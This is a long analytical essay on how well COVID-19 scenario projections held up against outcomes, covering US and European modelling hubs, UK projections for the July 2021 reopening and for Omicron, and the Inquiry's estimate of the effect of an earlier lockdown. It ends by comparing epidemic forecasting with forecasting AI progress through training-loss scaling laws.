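Howerton and colleagues first removed every week after an unforeseen variant had reached at least half of US infections, which cut 79 of 400 projection weeks across 7 of the 14 rounds. On average, such variants reached that share 22 weeks into the projection period, with a median of 16. The researchers describe the scenarios as staying close to reality for those 22 weeks, but the figure reflects only when variants took over. In the spring 2021 round, Delta took over after 13 weeks, yet actual vaccination coverage lay between the two assumed paths in only 3 weeks.

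For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario whose assumptions best matched later data on vaccination and variants. Where the data did not show which of two scenarios matched better, they kept both and weighted them equally. The selected combinations of scenario and week, which they call "plausible scenario-weeks", made up 31% of the total.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
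| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error relative to a no-change model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's error relative to four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The errors are weighted interval scores, so lower is better. The individual models were badly overconfident, missing more than half of the outcomes. Pooling their probabilities corrected much of this because it preserved the differences between their projections, although the ensemble still missed about one outcome in five. The ensemble had a lower error than the no-change model overall, but in its worst round for cases its error was more than three times the no-change model's.

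The Forecast Hub updated its four-week-ahead forecasts every week. Its forecast for a week in September used data up to August, while a projection made in the spring used data from no later than March. The forecasts did better, as expected with more recent data, but a hospital planning in the spring could not have had them.

Howerton and colleagues chose the plausible weeks afterwards, which gives the projections an advantage over the forecasts. In April 2021, nobody knew which of the four scenarios would turn out closest, and each Forecast Hub team had only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues looked only at the scenarios' assumptions, so the advantage is smaller than if they had picked the projections with the best scores. Still, their results describe how well the models did for someone who already knew the right scenario and when to stop using it.

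If the models were good and the selection worked, the plausible scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 cases (14 rounds with three outcomes each). In the rest, the ensemble did at least as well with worse assumptions, so it was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The selection is also crude, because it treats a scenario that nearly matched reality the same as one that was only the least wrong of four. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions, which would be a better test but would require the teams to redo their work.

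### Missing the increases

Hospitals may care less about the exact number of patients than about whether it will rise. Howerton and colleagues labelled each week as rising, flat or falling, based on the change over the previous two weeks, with thresholds chosen so that a third of observations were flat. The ensemble's median gave the right label 43% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, and assuming the current trend would continue gave 34%. The four-week-ahead forecasts also scored 43%, even though they used newer data.

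The ensemble did worst on increases, correctly projecting only 24% of them. It projected a decrease for another 23% of them and no change for the rest. When it projected an increase, it was right 45% of the time.

Pooling is part of the reason. Suppose three models each project one sharp wave, in June, July and August respectively. In any of those months, two of the three project few cases, so the median stays low all summer even though every model projects a wave. The ensemble's 95th percentile gives more warning. It rose in 46% of the weeks when the real numbers did, but only 38% of its rises were correct, so a hospital that prepared for every rise would often prepare unnecessarily.

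### The assumption nobody could check

Howerton and colleagues could compare 19 of the scenario factors with later evidence, and the true value fell between the two levels for 14 of them. They could not check the separate NPI factor in each of the third, fourth and fifth rounds, because they found no detailed enough data on how well the measures worked and how far people followed them.

Data on phone movements and government orders were plentiful, but they do not show whether precautions fell by 50% or 80%. A phone's location does not show whether its owner is wearing a mask or sitting by an open window. Each team also estimated the March level within its own model, so a 50% fall meant something slightly different in each one. Runge and colleagues write that some things, such as the effect of an NPI, may remain unmeasurable even after the projection period ends. Participants at the 2023 workshop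 described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* also identified a lack of real-time data on behaviour.

The missing data make it hard to separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. In the round from spring 2021, Howerton and colleagues had to treat both levels of NPI use as equally plausible. If precautions fell by 20%, or fell and then recovered, the error is attributed to the models. Some of the gap between the ensemble's 79% coverage and the ideal 95% may therefore come from wrong assumptions about behaviour, but nobody can say how much. We also cannot tell whether the overly large wave projected in that round came from assuming that people would relax too quickly.

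The hub soon stopped using NPIs as a factor. Runge and colleagues classify them as a decision in the first four rounds and an uncertainty in the fifth, because by May 2021 health agencies seemed "somewhat resigned" to what individuals chose to do. From the sixth round on, the factors were vaccination, variants and fading immunity. Behaviour remained in the scenarios through vaccine uptake, but precautions became a background assumption.

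The Delta wave came soon after. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the seventh round, in which nine teams used data up to 3 July. The scenarios assumed that Delta was 40% or 60% more transmissible than Alpha and that vaccination would level off at 70% or 80% of eligible people. In the worst scenario, cases peaked in September at 414,000 a week. The ensemble projected 218,000 cases over the first four weeks, but the country reported 1,256,000, nearly six times as many. The models did well at ranking the states from least to most affected.

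The projections failed even though most later estimates of Delta's transmissibility fell within the assumed range. Howerton and colleagues name several likely causes: vaccine protection faded faster than expected; Delta differed from earlier strains in other ways, such as the time between successive infections; and people changed their behaviour in response to the low case numbers of early summer. The last of these is behavioural feedback. Comparing the scenarios does not show how much it contributed, because Truelove and colleagues let each team choose its assumptions about NPI use and kept them the same across the four scenarios.

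The hub's projections for the first Omicron wave, in the winter of 2021–22, were unusually good. They followed the wave closely for three months and were more accurate than the four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and hospital admissions. Howerton and colleagues are not sure why, but they point to good early data from South Africa and to a simpler situation, in which Omicron could infect many people with some immunity and behaviour was relatively stable.

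The two waves fit the idea that the projections work when behaviour is stable and fail when it changes, but the waves also differed in the virus, the vaccines and the quality of the early data. Howerton and colleagues had no direct measure of precautions in either wave, and they offered their explanations after seeing the results.

### What fixed behaviour leaves out

In the spring 2021 scenarios, precautions decline on a preset schedule regardless of how many people die. Behaviour is therefore exogenous, even though the schedule differs between scenarios. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (2025) describes this approach as the most common way to include changing behaviour in epidemic models.

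Suppose immunity has lowered the reproduction number to 1.6 for people who take no precautions, and precautions cut transmission by 20%. Rt is then 1.6 × 0.8, or 1.28. If precautions stay at that level and immunity doesn't increase further, infections grow tenfold in eight weeks. After the usual delay, deaths rise from 0.5 to 5 per million per day.

If people instead respond to deaths according to the formula β0/(1 + α·f), with α still at 0.5, transmission also falls by 20% at 0.5 deaths per million per day, so the two models agree on the first day. But as deaths rise, people take more care, and growth stops at (1.6 − 1)/0.5, or 1.2 deaths per million per day. If people react without delay, deaths are close to that level after eight weeks, about a quarter of what the fixed schedule gives.

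Adding a second schedule does not solve the problem. If precautions cut transmission by only 8%, infections still grow 37-fold in eight weeks, so the scenarios now include two runaway waves instead of one. People might also start on the less cautious schedule and move to the more cautious one as deaths rise, so two fixed levels can bracket the average caution over six months and still get the shape of the epidemic wrong.

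Assuming fixed behaviour also distorts comparisons between policies, which are the main reason for making scenarios. Suppose the reproduction number would be 1.6 if people took no precautions, and extra vaccination would lower it to 1.4.

| | Daily deaths per million after eight weeks, precautions fixed | Daily deaths per million at which growth stops, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra vaccination | 5.0 | 1.2 |
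| With extra vaccination | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reduction | 71% | 33% |

When people respond to the death toll, vaccination saves a smaller share of lives than it would under fixed behaviour, because people relax as deaths fall. The rest of the benefit is greater freedom, since people need to cut transmission by only 29%, instead of 38%, to stop the epidemic growing. A projection that assumes fixed behaviour and counts only deaths overstates the lives saved and leaves out the added freedom.

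Six of the hub's first 17 rounds combined a decision with an uncertainty to test whether the best decision depended on that uncertainty, and according to Runge and colleagues it never did. This is reassuring about variants and fading immunity, the uncertainties in those rounds, but none of the six varied how strongly people react to danger. In a study that Rahmandad and colleagues cite, including that reaction changed the recommended order of vaccination.

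A scenario can let behaviour respond to the epidemic instead of fixing it in advance. In one IHME scenario, US states imposed restrictions when deaths reached 8 per million per day. Reiner and colleagues chose this threshold because 90% of earlier restrictions had begun at or below that death rate. The rule alone reduced projected deaths from 1.05 million to 511,000. The United States had recorded just over 500,000 deaths by the end of February 2021, but this does not show that governments followed the rule, because voluntary caution could have produced a similar total.

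A hub could likewise make the strength of the reaction one of its two factors, with a low and a high value of α instead of two schedules. The teams would still have to choose those values, and data from early in an epidemic are little help in estimating them. By 2021, however, they had a year of waves to work from. Modellers often include behaviour when they look further ahead. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (2026) found some behavioural component in 15 of 23 models used for longer forecasts or scenarios, though these components do not necessarily respond to the simulated epidemic.

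### Other hubs, other diseases

The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub began in March 2022 to support the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's public health agency, and copied much of the American design. Its second round had four scenarios, which combined a booster campaign for either people over 60 or all adults with either high or low vaccine effectiveness. The hub then had each team submit up to 100 complete simulated epidemics per scenario instead of quantiles for each week.

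Weekly quantiles do not show which weekly values come from the same simulation. If the upper quantile is 1,000 cases in each of ten weeks, a total of 10,000 may be almost impossible, because no single simulation stays that high for all ten weeks. Sherratt and colleagues had complete simulations, so they could calculate the total and peak of each one. The total was higher than in the previous year in 10% of the 5,920 simulations for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, a figure they could not have calculated from weekly quantiles.

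They could also keep using the simulations after submission. As new data arrived, they gave more weight to the simulations that had matched it best so far, regardless of scenario. This gradually turns a set of scenarios into something like a forecast. The range usually stayed wide, but in some cases the data ruled out some epidemic shapes.

The ECDC's current hub, RespiCompass, covered influenza and COVID-19 in 2024–25, and its *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)* added respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). RespiCompass calls its projections "thought exercises" to discourage people from reading them as predictions. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, British modellers likewise describe their results as plausible scenarios rather than detailed forecasts.

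*Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* describes how the CDC and the Scenario Modeling Hub extended the method to influenza for the 2022–23 season, with four scenarios that varied existing immunity and the impact of vaccines. For RSV in 2023–24, the Scenario Modeling Hub added a fifth scenario without the new vaccines and antibody treatments to show their potential impact. The CDC still used the COVID-19 and influenza hubs, along with expert judgement and past data, in the March 2026 update of its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*.

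Setting up a hub used to mean writing new software to collect, check and combine the teams' files. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) presents a shared set of free tools for this. Organisers write a settings file that specifies what teams should predict, for which places and how far ahead. The software checks each submission against that file, and organisers can then use it to build and score ensembles, averaging either quantiles or probabilities. Nearly two dozen hubs use the tools, including some that serve the CDC, the ECDC and California's health department. In a new epidemic, they could save weeks when time matters most. They make it easier to compare predicted cases with reported ones, but they cannot supply the missing data on precautions.

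The hub's COVID-19 round for April 2024 to April 2025 shows that fixing the virus's evolution in advance causes a similar problem to fixing behaviour. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine models under three vaccination policies and two rates at which the virus escapes immunity. The models projected that the largest wave would come in December or January, but a large wave peaked in August 2024 and a smaller one followed in the winter. The scenarios assumed a constant average rate of immune escape, whereas a variant with strong escape arrived in the summer and a weaker one in the winter. The ensemble's 95% intervals for weekly deaths still contained close to 95% of the outcomes.

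Loo and colleagues say the round is valuable for comparing vaccination policies, not for predicting the season. They projected that, with fast immune escape, recommending vaccination for everyone would prevent 9,000 deaths compared with recommending it for no one. The United States did recommend it for everyone that year, so no one could observe how many people would have died without that recommendation.

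## Whether a conditional projection can be shown to be wrong

When a projection does not match what happened, the modeller can reply that people did not behave as the scenario assumed, and sometimes that is true. But if modellers can always give this reply, no projection can be shown to be wrong, and a minister has no reason to trust the model.

A conditional projection is tested only if its assumptions held, but modellers often infer from the outcome whether they did. Suppose a model projects 3,000 hospital admissions a day and the actual number is 2,000. The modeller can calculate how cautious people would have to have been for the model to produce 2,000. But the model could also produce 2,000 if people had behaved exactly as assumed and the vaccine had worked better than expected.

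Properly testing a conditional projection requires either evidence about behaviour that does not come from the epidemic curve or an outcome that behaviour barely affects, such as the share of hospital patients who die. The modeller also has to state the behavioural assumption as a number beforehand. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub scored projections for weeks when a scenario's assumptions roughly matched events, but those weeks were hard to identify because nobody had measured precautions.

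### Rerunning CovidSim

One test is to give a model the policies a country actually adopted. Report 9 did not model Britain's lockdown, so Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, simulated it with the public version of the CovidSim code. They started school closure, case isolation, household quarantine and general distancing in late March and kept them for 91 days. They set the start of the epidemic so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April, most of them infected before the measures began. Simulated deaths matched recorded deaths best with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, well above the 2.0 to 2.6 in Report 9.

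The program could therefore reproduce the first wave, but not with the inputs used in March 2020. The Imperial team had assumed too low an R0 and too late a start to the epidemic, and neither error concerns how people reacted to lockdown.

This success is limited because Rice and colleagues chose R0 after seeing the deaths. They acknowledge that they could also have fitted the data by changing other parameters. As in the models of Santiago, a higher R0 can offset a larger cut in contacts, and only the speed of growth before lockdown distinguishes that combination from a lower R0 with a smaller cut.

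The best fit also implied that about 10% of the population had caught the virus, while antibody surveys found about 5%, though the surveys may have missed some infections. Nobody could check the projected demand for intensive-care beds, on which Report 9 based its main argument, because NHS England had stopped publishing occupancy figures in March. Matching the outcome of the policies Britain adopted also does not confirm the model's results for other policies. For example, the rerun again found that adding school closures to a three-month mitigation programme raises total deaths, but Britain never ran that programme.

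In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) varied the inputs instead of looking for one set that fits. With advice from the Imperial team, they narrowed CovidSim's 940 inputs to the 19 that mattered most, gave each a plausible range, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

The relative uncertainty in deaths was three times that of the inputs in the stricter scenario and twice in the looser one. If the inputs are uncertain by 20%, projected deaths are uncertain by 40% to 60%. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, with a small chance of five or six times as many. Half to two thirds of the variation came from the latent period and two behavioural inputs, which were how far distancing reduces contacts in the community and how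 long people with symptoms wait before isolating.

Even with these wide ranges, the model matched the recorded deaths poorly. Edeling and colleagues kept R0 and the rules for switching restrictions on and off fixed within each scenario. Britain did not follow those rules, so a defender of the model can still argue that the scenario never happened. But that argument does not explain the error in the opening weeks, when simulated infections rose too slowly. Unexpected caution would have made real deaths lower than the model's, and they were higher.

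### Testing the difference between policies

For an official choosing between two policies, the difference in outcomes matters more than the level under either one. An error that multiplies both projections by the same factor, such as one about severity, does not change their ratio. A test could therefore score the projected difference.

Accurate forecasts of case or death counts don't show that a model's conditional projections are right. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, found a median error of only 7% to 13% six weeks ahead for models released in October. A model can achieve errors that small by extending the recent trend, even if it contains no useful information about the effect of closing restaurants.

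Checking a projected difference between two scenarios requires two similar places, one that followed each scenario, like the neighbouring counties in the American studies of stay-at-home orders. Even then, people's reactions narrow the difference, as in the earlier vaccination example. Infections climb in the place without an order, and people there take more care. The comparison can therefore show a smaller benefit than a model with fixed behaviour projected, even if everything else in the model was correct.

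England provides two cases in which the government did follow a path that its modellers had projected.

### The reopening of July 2021

England lifted its third lockdown in four steps. Ministers had planned the last step, which removed all legal limits on social contact, for 21 June 2021, but the Delta variant was spreading. SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup of SAGE, warned of a large resurgence of very uncertain size in its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 9 June. The government delayed the step by four weeks, to 19 July, so that more people could be vaccinated.

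Sajid Javid, the Health Secretary, warned publicly in early July that cases could reach 100,000 a day, and on 18 July Neil Ferguson told the BBC that this was almost inevitable. By then, confirmed cases in the UK had peaked at around 50,000 a day, and they nearly halved within two weeks. Ferguson's statement was a forecast that did not depend on a particular scenario, and it was wrong.

In the 7 July 2021 edition of its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions*, SPI-M-O advised that nobody could predict the timing of the peak until it had passed. The paper combined work by groups at Imperial, Warwick and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. In Warwick's runs with the central vaccine estimates, daily admissions peaked at about 500 to 950 if people took seven months to return to normal, and at 1,300 to 4,800 if they took one month. England then had between 500 and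 1,000 admissions a day from mid-July until mid-December.

A range from 500 to 4,800 is hard to contradict, but the individual scenarios differed, and those that assumed a rapid return to normal did not come true. This doesn't test the model itself, because people did not return to normal quickly. The assumption was still a fault in the advice, since the modellers had chosen it. Their central scenarios assumed that people would not react to rising infections at all.

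Warwick's team later went through its 2021 projections one by one in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*. For the summer wave, the errors were roughly these:

- Severity was a small error. Hospital stays were slightly shorter than assumed, and better treatment had probably helped to keep deaths below the earlier projections.
- Immunity was a large error in June, when the central assumption was that one vaccine dose gave 34% protection against infection with Delta. Later evidence supported the team's optimistic assumptions, and with those the admissions stayed inside the 95% interval until September. By July the estimates were much better, but the model still left out fading immunity, which helped to keep admissions high in the autumn.
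- Behaviour was the largest error in July. People mixed more during the European football championship and then less during the "pingdemic", when the NHS app told huge numbers of contacts to isolate. None of Warwick's seven scenarios included either event.

With Rt between about 1.2 and 1.4, a 17% to 29% fall in transmission was enough to stop growth, so events of this kind could plausibly reverse it. The Warwick team inferred behaviour mainly from hospital and testing data, the circular method described above. Its estimates agreed closely with Google's movement records in London and less well in the North West. This provides some independent support, but not enough to say how much of the fall behaviour caused.

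The same review shows that a projection can match the data even when its assumptions are wrong. In March 2021, Warwick assumed that people would quickly return to mixing at each step and that the Alpha variant would stay dominant. People were more cautious than assumed, which alone would have made the projection too high, but Delta raised transmission by about 67%, which alone would have made it too low. These errors offset each other, and the median of one version matched hospital admissions very closely until late July.

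### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, Omicron infections in England were doubling about every two days. The government had introduced "Plan B", which included working from home and wearing masks in many indoor places. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) set out what might happen under Plan B alone and under measures comparable to two earlier steps out of lockdown, Step 1, when schools were open but most other places were shut, and Step 2, when shops were open and restaurants could serve outdoors.

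The government kept to Plan B, which was almost exactly the policy that the first scenario assumed. The last row of the table gives approximate peaks from the official daily counts.

| England, winter 2021–22 | Peak admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Projected, Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Projected, measures like Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Projected, measures like Step 1 | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |
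| Recorded, Plan B only | 2,000–2,500 | 200–300 |

Both outcomes were below the entire range for Plan B. They look like the projections for something close to a lockdown. The gap in admissions was wider than the table suggests, because official counts included people who came to hospital for another reason and tested positive. SPI-M-O noted that Warwick's model left these people out. The near-term statement in the same paper was much more accurate. SPI-M-O thought it highly likely that admissions would reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year, and they were near the top of that range. Many of those patients had already caught the virus when the modellers wrote the statement.

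Lower severity partly explains why the projections were too high. Caution reduces admissions and deaths by similar proportions, but admissions were about a quarter below the bottom of their projected range and deaths were more than half below theirs. Something besides caution must have lowered the number of deaths per admission, though patients admitted for reasons other than COVID-19 account for some of the drop. The comparison is rough because SPI-M-O assembled each range from many model runs by different groups.

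Lower severity cannot explain the whole gap between projection and outcome, however. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) distinguishes intrinsic severity from realised severity. Intrinsic severity compares the risk from Omicron and Delta in people of the same age with the same immunity. Realised severity compares everyone who catches each variant, so it can fall just because more of the infected are vaccinated. LSHTM assumed that Omicron's intrinsic severity was the same as Delta's. Warwick tried combined reductions in severity of up to 90%. When it cut severity to 20% of Delta's, projected admissions still peaked at 3,000 to 9,000 a day, which was higher than the actual peak.

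Errors about immunity are harder to isolate. Both groups fitted their models to the same rapid growth but explained it differently. Warwick assumed that Omicron was two to four times as transmissible as Delta and that a past Delta infection gave 90% protection. LSHTM assumed a much smaller increase in transmissibility and only 24% to 44% protection. The growth rate alone could not show which assumptions were closer to the truth, although the difference affects how much restrictions would achieve.

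Protection against severe disease mattered more directly. Warwick's basic assumption was that a booster prevented 85% of severe Omicron cases, which SPI-M-O said might be pessimistic. If the true figure were 95%, only a third as many boosted people would fall seriously ill. Warwick's runs with lower "severity" also represent better vaccine protection, so the results cannot show which of the two assumptions was wrong.

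The list of assumptions gives "None" for voluntary behaviour change in both models. Yet four days earlier, SPI-M-O had written that admissions had probably held steady at 500 to 1,000 a day since July because people changed their behaviour without being ordered to. It warned that this could happen again and turn a sharp peak into a long plateau.

People were already changing their behaviour. Journeys on the London Underground had fallen 26% in a week and 23% of concert ticket holders were not turning up, according to slides that government officials prepared around 17 December and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published. Plan B's advice to work from home explains some of the fall in journeys but not the empty concert seats. The officials thought it unlikely that a "behavioural shock" would slow the growth of infections from 40% to 10% a day. But admissions levelled off around the New Year,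 and they follow infections by seven to ten days, so infections must have stopped growing before the end of December.

Caution may not have been the only reason, because in both models infections could peak in late December as immunity built up, even if nobody became more careful. The minutes of the *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 23 December 2021* (2021) list changes in mixing, Plan B and different rates of spread in different groups as possible causes of an apparent slowdown. A later paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry still warned that a plateau in admissions might be due to the holidays and late data.

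The Omicron projections failed, and changes in behaviour explain only part of the error. The evidence is not enough to show what percentage of the error came from each of severity, immunity and caution.

### Who chooses the scenarios

Government and modellers both choose the assumptions behind a projection. Officials decide which policies to compare, and in 2021 the Cabinet Office supplied the expected speed of vaccination. Modellers choose most of the assumptions about the virus. They also have to make an assumption about how people will respond, which is often the most important one.

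Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, why it had not included a scenario in which Omicron was milder. JP Morgan had suggested in an investor note that, if South Africa's experience carried over, there would be a third as many COVID-19 patients in hospital at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier. According to City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*, Medley replied, "What would be the point of that?" He argued that best-case scenarios "do not inform anything".

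Showing ministers only severe waves makes sense if they are asking which measures would stop hospitals from being overwhelmed, since a mild wave needs none. It makes less sense if they are deciding whether to impose those measures, because that also depends on how likely a severe wave is. If restrictions do 10 units of harm and prevent 30 in a severe wave but none in a mild one, they are worthwhile only when the chance of a severe wave is above one in three. Showing a minister only severe waves encourages them to treat that chance as 100%.

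The criticism that milder scenarios were left out was only partly fair. Warwick had already used severities of 20% to 50% in its contribution to the 15 December table, but the published table omitted those values. The statement with the 10% runs appeared on 23 December. LSHTM also ran its model at 70%.

SPI-M-O mainly defended the scenarios by saying it could not assign probabilities to them. It expected good evidence on severity to take four to six weeks, and infections that double every two days grow 32-fold in ten days. One scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new SPI-M-O consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) said the South African reports were not directly transferable, partly because South Africa's population is much younger. Another, in an earlier Science Media Centre briefing, argued that if the bad scenarios were correct, it would probably be too late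 to act by the time evidence could have shown a better outcome.

This is a good argument for showing ministers the bad scenarios, but it doesn't justify leaving them to guess how likely those scenarios are. They still need a probability even if the forecast doesn't give one, because anyone who decides for or against restrictions is acting on some view of the odds.

The British government prepares for emergencies using a "reasonable worst case", a bad outcome plausible enough to plan for. Ordering spare beds for such a case is like buying insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the disaster never comes. In July 2021, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre recommended planning for a large wave while hoping that it would not happen. The same scenario is a poor basis for closing businesses, because closures do harm whether or not the disaster was coming.

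The Omicron projections came to be presented as forecasts in two steps. SPI-M-O had labelled its table "not forecasts or predictions", but two days later officials used the same ranges in their slides to show what keeping to Plan B "would mean". City A.M. then reported a warning in SAGE's papers of "potentially 6,000 deaths a day without restrictions". That figure was the top of a range that started at 600, and the range was for a country with Plan B restrictions in force. In March 2020 officials had made the opposite mistake by dismissing numbers as a worst case when Ferguson thought they were likely.

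Keeling and colleagues at Warwick argue that their projections were close enough to inform policy, and that a mismatch is often more instructive than a match because it exposes a wrong assumption. They say that a true forecast, which would include all the uncertainty about behaviour and new variants, would have intervals too wide to use. They also point out that modelling was one of the few parts of the advice that the public could see, which made it an easy target for people who disliked the policy.

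The last point holds only if someone can tell which assumption was wrong, and that is difficult when behaviour is inferred from the epidemic itself. The critics' best evidence also comes from Keeling and colleagues' own review. In three successive sets of projections, from March to June 2021, the team expected people to be less cautious than they were, which points to a systematic error rather than bad luck. The team corrected it in July by assuming a gradual return to normal, but the December models again left out any voluntary response to danger. SPI-M-O's reason was that Christmas could make people more or less cautious. That is a reason to model both possibilities, and SPI-M-O later reported that Warwick had added an illustrative scenario in which people voluntarily reduced their mixing.

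### The deaths an earlier lockdown would have avoided

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. This is a conditional projection about the past, so no future event can test it. The Inquiry calculated the figure from a projected reduction of 48%, taken from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and other colleagues of his at Imperial. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates the modelling to 2021.

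In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the Inquiry's summary, which had stated that modelling "has established" the reduction. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, wrote that this overstated the certainty. He had also asked Ferguson exactly what the model had changed. In the model, both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March began a week earlier, but the summary mentioned only the lockdown.

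The difference matters because people had already reduced their contacts in the week between the advice and the lockdown. In an invented epidemic, infections double every five days until the advice and halve every ten days once lockdown begins. The table shows how many infections an earlier lockdown avoids, depending on the effect of the advice alone.

| Infections during the week of advice | Avoided if lockdown replaces the advice on 16 March | Avoided if advice and lockdown both come a week earlier |
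|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling every five days | 62% | 62% |
| Double every ten days | 45% | 62% |
| Stop growing | 24% | 62% |

If the advice had no effect, it makes no difference which change the model describes. The more people did voluntarily, the less an order on 16 March would have added. A reader who takes the Inquiry's number as the effect of the order alone therefore underestimates the effect of voluntary change. Wood's finding that fatal infections may have been falling before lockdown would put Britain towards the bottom of the table, while the Imperial model of 11 countries would put it nearer the top.

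Moving the advice to 9 March raises another problem, because Britain had recorded only a handful of deaths by then and people who react to danger might have followed the same advice less closely. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that they would have responded just as they did a week later. On the other hand, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that if the government had introduced the advisory restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or not needed at all.

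The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted part of the criticism in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He called the word "established" too definitive and noted that the full report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He added that the Imperial paper had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary measures, but said this did not change the Inquiry's position, which rested on all the evidence it had heard. Humpherson had not disputed the Inquiry's conclusion about timing.

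*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdown policy, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right about the wording of the summary. But uncertainty in the estimate is not evidence that an earlier lockdown would have had no effect. In the invented epidemic, an earlier lockdown still avoided about a quarter of infections even when advice alone had stopped all growth. The reduction would be close to zero only if infections had been falling under the advice almost as fast as they later fell under lockdown.

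## Where forecasting AI resembles forecasting an epidemic, and where it does not

Rice and colleagues could make CovidSim match Britain's first wave by changing its inputs, whereas Warwick's modellers underestimated the public's caution three times in a row. Only some parts of an epidemic model hold up under new conditions, so we need a way to tell which parts will before we apply the COVID-19 record to forecasting AI.

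### Two moons

In *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, the philosopher Northcott (2022) compares predicting the path of a newly discovered moon with predicting that of a toy moon, which a child carries round a toy planet on a string. Newton's law of gravity works for the real moon because it holds everywhere. A comet may knock the moon off course, but the law still gives one of the forces correctly, and the forecaster can add the comet's effect. For the toy moon, the rule that children carry on with what they enjoy will often predict the next orbit. The rule fails when the child gets hungry or a friend wants a turn, and the forecaster can learn of either only by watching that child.

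People can trust a model of a stable relation, such as gravity, in a new place after testing it elsewhere, even when the data are noisy. The rule about children is unstable, and a model of an unstable relation has to be tested again each time someone uses it.

Northcott argues that pandemic models should be tailored to the particular outbreak. Report 9 adapted a model built for influenza and predicted that stopping mass gatherings would have little effect. That may be true of influenza, but large gatherings seem to have caused a disproportionate share of COVID-19 infections. Northcott prefers a December 2020 paper in which Erik Volz and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Report 9, estimated how much more transmissible the Alpha variant was. They studied only England that autumn and used simple models. They also drew on five lines of evidence, all of which indicated that the variant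 increased the reproduction number by roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

Volz and colleagues also checked whether Alpha merely had a shorter incubation period. If it did, its cases should have fallen faster than the old strain's wherever infections were declining, but they did not. They still warned against applying the estimate of Alpha's advantage to periods without strict distancing, and that advantage does seem to have changed later.

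A model can be stable in part, so Northcott goes too far in concluding that CovidSim's advice "carries no epistemic weight at all". The term for new infections, β·S·I/N, kept its form through every wave. Rahmandad and colleagues found signs that lengthening the forecast horizon favoured models built on this term over fitted curves more strongly after deaths had changed direction. The value of β did not carry over from one wave to the next, because it depends partly on people's choices. Northcott's stability criterion is therefore more useful for judging the parts of a model than for judging whole models. He writes only about pandemics, so applying the criterion to AI is an inference, as are the parallels between AI and epidemics that follow from it.

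### What plays the virus's part

The most regular pattern in AI is that training loss falls as computing power grows. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward it for solving problems and behaving as they want.

Training loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts after the first stage. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of exp(−0.69), or 50%.

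In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, in charts that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. For computing power C, the simplest version is

L = k·C^(−a)

If the exponent a is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by another 11%. News coverage does not change the exponent, just as it does not change the biology of a virus.

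OpenAI published its own models' losses in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress and use it in shared safety standards. The table's first column comes from the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the second follows from the definition of loss.

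| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
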